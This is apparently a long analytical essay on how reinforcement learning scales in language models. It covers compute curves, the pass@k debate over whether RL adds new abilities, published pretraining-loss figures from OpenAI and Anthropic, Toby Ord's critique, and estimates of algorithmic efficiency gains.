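Longer answers raise the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model takes more than four times as long to get halfway to it. If both runs start from a score of 0.20, the fitted curves cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two settings in a 4,000 GPU-hour trial would therefore choose shorter answers, which score lower in a long run. Early results can also be misleading when comparing whole recipes. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe improved at first but became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

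A pure gain in speed can therefore lead indirectly to a higher ceiling. On the fitted curves, again starting from 0.20, a developer with 16,000 GPU-hours would reach 59.8% with the standard settings and only 49.4% with longer answers. If better software made each GPU-hour do the work of four, the standard settings would reach 60.9% and longer answers 62.9%. Most of the developer's gain would come from switching to longer answers, a setting that learns more slowly but has a higher ceiling.

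The choice of starting model had the largest effect. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. The two models also differ in pretraining, so size may not be the only reason.

### How pretraining shapes the RL curve

Testing many combinations of pretraining and RL on large language models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, trained them to imitate worked-out lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

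Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Over the range that the researchers studied, the score followed a simple rule:

score = score at a reference budget + slope × log10(RL compute ÷ reference budget)

The first term depends on pretraining loss, and the slope depends mainly on the amount of pretraining data. If the slope is 10 points, ten times as much RL compute adds 10 points, and halving the cost of RL adds about 3. The same saving therefore raises the score more for a model pretrained on more data. Under this rule, each further 10-point gain also takes ten times as much RL compute as the one before, which is consistent with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that RL scales poorly.

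Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mostly mathematical text, when they started RL from 14 different points in its pretraining. For chess, their fitted rule put the best share of total compute for RL at about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. The leading laboratories have also raised RL's share as their budgets grew, but these percentages are not a reliable guide for models thousands of times larger.

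They also warn that a run has to get close to levelling off before anyone can estimate its ceiling reliably, and most of their own runs stopped too early. Khatri and colleagues could extrapolate because their fits included data from well past the midpoint, for example the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a curve with a Cmid of about 2,500. A short trial can measure how fast a method learns at first, but it gives little information about the method's ceiling.

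Some pretraining is necessary before RL works, though perhaps less than researchers had assumed. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes RL runs that started from copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at successive points in its pretraining. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the best of four RL runs with different random seeds raised the model's score on primary-school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%, but some of the others brought no improvement. After 10 billion tokens, the gains were reliable. On harder competition problems, RL added 5 to 10 points at every stage, but the resulting models never caught up with those that had first learned from written solutions.

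The best model size for RL is harder to determine. In a Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch to play two video games. The best model size, measured in operations per game frame, grew roughly as total compute to the power of 0.43 or 0.44. So with ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large and played about 3.7 times as many frames. But in Craftax, a survival game, the best size did not always increase with compute.

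Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which learning one skill temporarily holds back others, and argue that scaling laws do not exist for every RL environment. They also found that average game scores extrapolated poorly, while a rating based on how often one agent outscored another extrapolated well. Their small image-processing networks had no pretraining, so the exponents are weak evidence about language models. Average scores could well extrapolate poorly for language-model agents too, since a benchmark score may stay flat while the skills behind it improve.

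### New abilities or existing ones

Because the pretrained model strongly influences the highest score RL can reach, researchers disagree about whether RL adds any abilities that the pretrained model lacks. Some hold that RL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, while others hold that it makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce occasionally.

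The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model (the model before RL) solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and the second on 0.1%. Average success on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL model has only a 23% chance of solving the second. If RL had added new abilities, the RL model should still do better than the base model when both get many attempts.

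Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning (RL) usually did not increase a model's reasoning capacity. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

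The base models also gave a high probability to the RL models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced those solutions themselves. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL as practised in early 2025 did not create new ways of reasoning, but they left open whether much longer training or tasks with many steps would change this.

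Even if RL can't take a model beyond the problems its base model occasionally solves, faster RL could still bring large gains. With six different RL algorithms, the trained model's success rate on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts), which would leave all six far from that limit.

One reason to expect such a limit is that the problems most in need of new reasoning provide no reward, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. *On the Limits of RLVR* proves that RL with verifiable rewards mostly keeps to solutions the base model could already produce.

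RL can also make a model stop finding solutions that it could find before training. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), this happens mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, because training commits the model to one approach and the rarer successful ones disappear. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which different problems share strategies. In that model, once the strategies have specialized, every update that raises the average success rate on a single attempt must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

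### Evidence for new abilities

One objection to the pass@k test is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RL reduces such guesses and encourages correct reasoning, an improvement that checking only final answers can miss.

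Guessing probably does not explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on some of the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for five out of six. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guessed program rarely passes all its tests. But six problems is a very small sample, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Longer training may also change the outcome. *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues say this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Keeping it stable required several measures, including periodic resets.

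*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a clear case at a larger scale, using RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might still catch up with many more attempts. But even with 256 attempts, it did not match the RL model's score with eight.

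The difficulty of the training problems also seems to matter. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, extra rollouts on hard problems made the model more consistent and increased the number of problems it solved at least once. *Composition-RL* (2026) also reports higher pass@k at every model size after training on problems made by combining existing ones.

The chess models showed both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it strengthened wrong moves more often. Success on one attempt rose steadily, while success within 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models.

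Earlier training may also affect the result. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from pretraining. When the model had first learned to imitate solutions to the same questions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Earlier training cannot be the full explanation, because the mathematics models of Yue and colleagues also went straight from pretraining to RL and still scored lower at large k than they had before RL.

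In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where RL changes a model's text. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" was enough alone to recover about a third of the gain.

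The base model can evidently do most of the reasoning itself. But its AIME score did not improve when the researchers made it favour its own most probable solutions more strongly, without using the RL model. RL had therefore changed particular decisions, not just made the model more confident. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%, so the gain from RL does not seem to require a loss of variety.

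### Why long tasks may be different

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching for information or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. It can fail at a long task almost every time even if each step is easy. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent has an 80% chance of getting through each one, including by correcting its own mistakes. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If the chance per step rises to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly make this look like a new ability, although the agent has only become more reliable at things it could already do.

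Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL agent solved 81 out of 100 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, both solved 84. The difference on the search questions is weak evidence, since the RL agent solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

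The contrast with imitation was stronger. A model trained on worked examples for the same 200 questions solved only 73. The RL agent solved nine problems that this model could not, and missed only one that this model solved.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that RL agents consistently outperformed their base models on four interactive benchmarks, including programming and database tasks, and stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. But the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents were allowed only a few turns.

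RL had not generally improved the model's individual actions. When the researchers placed the RL model and the base model in the same situations, the RL model chose the better next action in 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such mistakes, the RL model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

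Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model gave the RL agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own actions, but gave the agent's complete successful sequences a far lower probability than the RL model did. On long tasks, the two camps may therefore both be describing the same change correctly. RL can recombine and stabilize existing skills until the agent finishes work that it practically never finished before, which counts as greater capability for anyone estimating what a model can do in practice.

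### What small mathematics experiments can show about frontier agents

Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour run is large for published research. It used as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's run, though on faster chips and with a far smaller model. The leading laboratories now use much larger budgets and longer, more varied tasks.

Some lessons probably carry over beyond mathematics. A comparison at a small budget can favour the wrong method. Better pretraining makes RL more productive, which held for chess as well as mathematics. A joint run on mathematics and programming followed a separate, predictable curve for each subject, which is some evidence that the curve is not specific to mathematics. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work.

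The numerical ceilings are unlikely to apply to frontier laboratories. ScaleRL trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of about 53,000 problems, and Cheng and colleagues argue that scores should level off when neither the model nor the problems change. Frontier laboratories regularly change both. Each time they add harder tasks or start from a better pretrained model, they begin a new curve with more room to improve, and savings that had almost stopped helping on the old curve become useful again.

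Training speed is also harder to predict for agents, because slow software tests can limit it however efficient the training code is. If the developer allows too few turns, an evaluation may show almost no benefit from RL even though the agent has become much better at recovering from mistakes. To find out how much a saving helps such an agent, a laboratory would have to measure the agent's own curve on realistic tasks with a realistic number of turns.

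## How much of recent progress came from reinforcement learning

If most of a lab's progress comes from pretraining, halving the cost of RL will not make the lab progress much faster. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that can be used to roughly separate the contributions of the two stages.

### Equal pretraining, unequal scores

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 40%, the loss for that token is −ln(0.40), or about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.904 means that the correct tokens had a geometric mean probability of 40.5%, and a loss of 0.876 means 41.6%.

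Kaplan compared losses with scores on a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both report his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
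| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Each laboratory measures loss on its own text, so loss can be used to compare pretraining only between models from the same company, and not, for example, between a Claude model and a GPT model.

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much pretraining improvements raised scores at the time, because it was a larger model without o1's long reasoning. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a loss difference of 0.002 would account for less than one point, leaving about 21 points for everything after pretraining. This estimate comes from a single pair of models, but the rate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Kaplan describes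 loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan's comparison holds pretraining roughly constant, but "everything after pretraining" includes several differences that vary together. OpenAI trained o3 with far more RL than GPT-4o, and o3 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It probably learned from newer and better training examples too. On some benchmarks, a model may also do better because it can use tools, such as a program that runs code.

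Some pairs of models in the table isolate the effect of RL better than others. Both o1 and o3 reason at length, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3, which scored 6.5 points higher. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was larger, at 15.5 points, but that step introduced large-scale RL and long answers together. Much of that gain may have come from the longer answers, or the first use of large-scale RL may improve scores more than a later increase does.

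An update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, popularly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 3 points higher than the original without long reasoning. That difference is too small to rely on, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 157 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, scored 7 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

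### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published a longer series of losses that includes models Kaplan's comparison leaves out. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. By the same conversion as before, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

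Pachocki also notes that chain of thought does not lower the loss. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in an existing text, and the model makes each prediction without writing out any reasoning first.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, which covers 13 models and uses text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The break does not depend on OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit. The ratio varies with how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

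The slower of the two rates is an average over a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was still at about the same level almost three years after GPT-4. The post infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

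The first half of this inference fits Kaplan's figures well. But OpenAI's pretraining may have improved even while the loss stayed flat, because a laboratory can use a better pretraining method to get the same loss from a smaller, cheaper model. Such a model reduces the cost of every rollout and makes long answers affordable to sell. GPT-4o cost users much less than GPT-4 had. Some of the credit for o1 and o3 may therefore belong to pretraining research that does not show up in the series. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help settle this.

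The revival in 2026 may also be partly a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have started from the public record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to where METR's fitted line bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and had plenty of unused compute for training. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation, to be preferred unless another fits the evidence better. If it is right, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog of improvements is used up.

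### Is the bend real?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI says it had little unseen text to test on.

A small test set adds noise, but every model predicts the same text, so much of the noise cancels in comparisons between models. Noise could easily explain the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The greater danger is that the text is unrepresentative, because it is all code from a single company. Recent models train more heavily on code, so they could have become much better at predicting OpenAI's software without improving as much at predicting anything else.

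Ivanov tested this second worry on models that anyone can download. He measured their losses separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result was nearly the same whichever set he used. That makes the problem with code look less serious, although nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check on OpenAI's models.

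A third possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear whether the published series corrects for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If two models' errors over a passage each add up to 900, the loss is 0.90 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for one that splits it into 900, even though both predict the passage equally well. If the new tokenizer had a larger vocabulary and the series doesn't correct for it, the change would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat period look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

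Kaplan adds that a developer can shift the figure by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. This matters most for proposals to limit loss, but it is also a reason to give small differences little weight.

### An estimate from open models

Ivanov's study gives the best numerical estimate of how much progress happens without better pretraining. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted:

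index = constant + a × loss + b × release date

The estimate of b, the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35 to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

That "something" again includes more than RL. It also covers longer answers, better training examples, and imitation of stronger models, a method open developers can use more than the leaders can. On the other hand, every model in the sample already reasons at length, so the study misses the initial jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, which was large at OpenAI.

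Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 appears to have come after pretraining, compared with about half for open models. Both estimates can be right, because they cover different companies and partly different years. A single percentage would be misleading anyway, because pretraining and RL make each other more effective. Suppose better pretraining alone would add 10 points to a model's score, more RL alone would add 15, and both together would add 35. RL's contribution is then 15 points if a developer adds it first and 25 if it comes second. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, for example, RL raised scores faster when the models had been pretrained on more games.

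### Does RL pay off mainly through longer answers?

Ord made a more fundamental criticism in October 2025. He accepted that reasoning models had improved a great deal, but argued that most of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. The developer pays for RL once, but the longer answers make the model more expensive every time it is used.

His evidence came from charts like the ones OpenAI published with o1. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line with either RL or thinking, but the line for RL is about half as steep. In symbols:

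gain from more thinking = s × log10(increase in thinking)

gain from more RL = (s ÷ 2) × log10(increase in RL)

Ten times as much RL gives half the gain of ten times as much thinking. Because the gains grow with the logarithm of the increase, this is the same gain as from √10, or about three, times as much thinking. By the same rule, 10,000 times as much RL gives the same gain as only 100 times as much thinking.

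Ord then asked how a developer should divide its effort between RL and thinking. With these slopes, it makes sense to increase thinking by twice as many powers of ten as RL, for example 10,000-fold for thinking and 100-fold for RL. Each tenfold increase in RL also improves performance half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. RL's direct contribution, with the length of answers held fixed, is then a quarter of the contribution from thinking, or 20% of the total. In one of his examples, RL had made it worthwhile for the model to think for about 30 times as long, and the extra length accounted for much more of the improvement than the better use of each token.

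Ord was as worried about the economics as about the slope. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays less than a dollar a day. If the next large improvement needs a thousand times as much computation per answer, most customers will not pay for it until chips and methods become much cheaper. Ord therefore expected growing compute to drive progress less than before. Others replied that users will pay more for a model that can complete longer tasks. That seems plausible for companies that buy programming work, but less so for people using a model to plan a holiday.

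The most important objection is that Ord's exchange rate between RL and extra thinking applies only while both models are still improving. Extra thinking helps up to a point, after which a model repeats the same reasoning or mistakes. RL seems to raise the level at which this happens. If one model levels off at 40% on a test however long it thinks, and RL lifts that level to 70%, no amount of extra thinking would let the first model match the second. One test would be to take a version of a model from before most of its RL, give it 100 times as much thinking, and see whether it matches a version with 10,000 times as much RL.

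Nobody has published results of that test on a frontier model. The smaller pass@k experiments had mixed results. Given many attempts, base models overtook RL-trained ones in the mathematics tests of Yue and colleagues, but not in the interactive tasks of Zhu and colleagues. Even in mathematics, extra attempts can help a user only if there is a way to pick out the right one. The objection is therefore strongest for long tasks, which the laboratories now train models to do.

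Ord partly accepted this point. He agreed that RL makes more thinking useful, and said he believed most of its value lay there. It is still disputed how much RL improves performance when answers stay the same length, and how long anyone can afford to keep lengthening them.

### Why the slope might be so poor

Ord also estimated that RL scales much worse than pretraining did. Earlier work had suggested that extra thinking was less effective than extra pretraining compute by a power of 3/2. RL was worse than thinking by a power of 2, so he multiplied the two and got a power of 3 (2 × 3/2) for RL compared with pretraining. By his estimate, a gain that once took 10 times as much pretraining compute would take 10³, or 1,000, times as much RL compute.

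Ord had linked RL's shallow slope to how little information a pass-or-fail reward provides. In pretraining the model learns from every token, and Ord estimated that this provides more than 10,000 times as much information for the same amount of compute. This difference can explain the shallow slope only if it grows during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but stay just as steep.

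It does grow, because rollouts get longer. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average answer lengthened almost steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, and each answer still earned only one reward. The effect on the slope is easy to work out:

compute = steps × tokens per step

If tokens per step grow in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. This would account for an exponent of 2 out of Ord's 3, and he agreed that it might be a large part of the explanation.

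There is also reason to expect the slope to improve. When RL budgets were small, adding compute was cheaper than finding more good problems, so developers probably overused the problems they had. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense for them to spend more on finding new problems. One critic guessed for these reasons that RL would be worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2. The same gain would then take 32 to 100 times as much RL compute, which is still expensive but far less than 1,000 times.

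Halving the cost of RL is like doubling the RL budget. This is equivalent to using 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as much pretraining compute with Ord's power of 3, and 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as much with a power of 1.5. By Ord's ratio, it is also equivalent to having the model think for about 1.4 times as long per answer.

### What the models of 2026 add

By 2026, the laboratories had nearly exhausted the easiest way to increase RL, which was to move chips to it from another stage of training. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the share of compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use for RL and related training had grown elevenfold since early 2024, to 55%, so it can now rise by a factor of at most 1.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of informal notes, dprkay (2026) also guesses that the share may be impossible to double again. Further growth must come from larger total budgets or more efficient RL. This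 fits Ord's forecast that the easy gains would end, and it makes savings more important to the laboratories than before.

Progress did not slow down, however. At OpenAI, better pretraining may have taken over from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points from a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year to the index, but the index did not rise nearly that fast. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own, even though the loss began to fall much faster.

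METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on December 5. They think models differ both in the quality of their pretraining and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Earlier models could score better by using long answers well, even though their loss barely changed. If newer models improved more through lower loss and less through further gains in using long answers, the index could keep rising at the same rate. This explanation would mean that the contribution from RL and longer answers has shrunk, as Ord expected.

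But the same data can be read in other ways. OpenAI's code may exaggerate the improvement in pretraining. The index may also not be sensitive enough to show a change, because researchers keep replacing benchmarks as models master them. dprkay suspects this could make progress look like a straight line. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its reports.

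In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same RL speed-up reaching Anthropic a year later, since each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

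The timing makes this a serious possibility, but Anthropic changed several things at once. METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic also introduced Mythos, a stronger family of models. When dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with a one-time jump for Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier slope, less than double. The error bars are wide enough to be consistent with either explanation.

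The mathematical results of 2026 are just as hard to attribute to one cause. Pachocki associates them with a loss of about 0.76, and gw guesses that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet about 10,000 AI agents worked on that problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026). The result depended on both better pretraining and a great deal of thinking, and RL taught the agents to make use of the time.

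## Whether algorithmic savings have sped up the frontier before

Researchers have been finding cheaper ways to train neural networks for well over a decade. If these savings speed up progress at the frontier, capabilities should have risen faster when training costs fell faster. Checking this requires measuring both rates, and both measurements have wide margins of error.

### Measuring the fall in compute

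Estimates of algorithmic efficiency hold performance fixed to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made such an estimate for image recognition. Their baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs far more accurately than its rivals. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cheaper chips alone would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period.

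Researchers have also found savings in reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from about a year earlier, with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 and surpassed the original with a fifth of the compute. But the second Dota run started with settings that OpenAI had worked out during the first, and the fivefold figure doesn't include the compute used to find them.

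Older fields of computing show a similar pattern. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress over several decades as better hardware had. Grace considered these figures optimistic, since people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

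Retraining a decade of language models would cost too much, so Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results instead. In their model, a better method acts as if the network had more parameters or had read more text than it really did. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two, so their growth rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The study's central estimate is that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, as it would if parameters and data each doubled every 16.8 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year (95% interval about 1.8 to 6.4). The preferred version of the model assumes that efficiency grew at a steady rate, so it cannot show whether the savings sped up.

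A newer estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, is about sixfold a year. It replaces pretraining loss with a capability score that works across many benchmarks. The underlying formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because C is on the same scale for every model, researchers can compare models that never took the same tests, then ask how much training compute successive models needed to reach the same C.

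| Work | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | about sixfold | 4.6 months |

The rows of the table measure different things, so they don't establish that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues' pretraining estimate excludes RL. The estimate based on comparing benchmark capability with training compute includes RL, and it also counts as algorithmic progress anything else that raises scores without raising training compute, such as better training examples or longer answers. The sixfold estimate also falls just inside the earlier study's interval, so the two language-model estimates may not disagree.

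### Savings that appear only at large scale

All three estimates treat a method's advantage as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that this poorly describes the two changes that mattered most. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the 2022 discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

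The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline model. Efficiency appears to improve whenever training compute grows, even without new algorithms, if the baseline is an LSTM, but most of that improvement disappears if it is an early Transformer.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how much this could distort a laboratory's own estimate. In the example, the laboratory's 2025 model took 10^25 operations to train and its 2026 model took 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The laboratory then trains a smaller model with 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. Matching that model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale, and the rest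 of the apparent gain came from using more compute.

Davidson thinks the distortion is modest for companies that measure every few months, because budgets grow only a little between measurements. It is much larger over a decade. In another of his examples, a design that saves about 10% of the compute in a small run cuts compute by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times as large.

Very few equivalent measurements exist for RL. In the ScaleRL experiments, training runs with longer answers learned more slowly but reached a higher ceiling, which suggests that some RL methods also help only in large runs.

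### Anthropic's account

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave supporting figures. He said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

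Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than any other training run it knew of. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the Claude models released between February and July 2026 scored between 152 and 162. If any of those Claude models was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it outscored Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the compute, within about a year.

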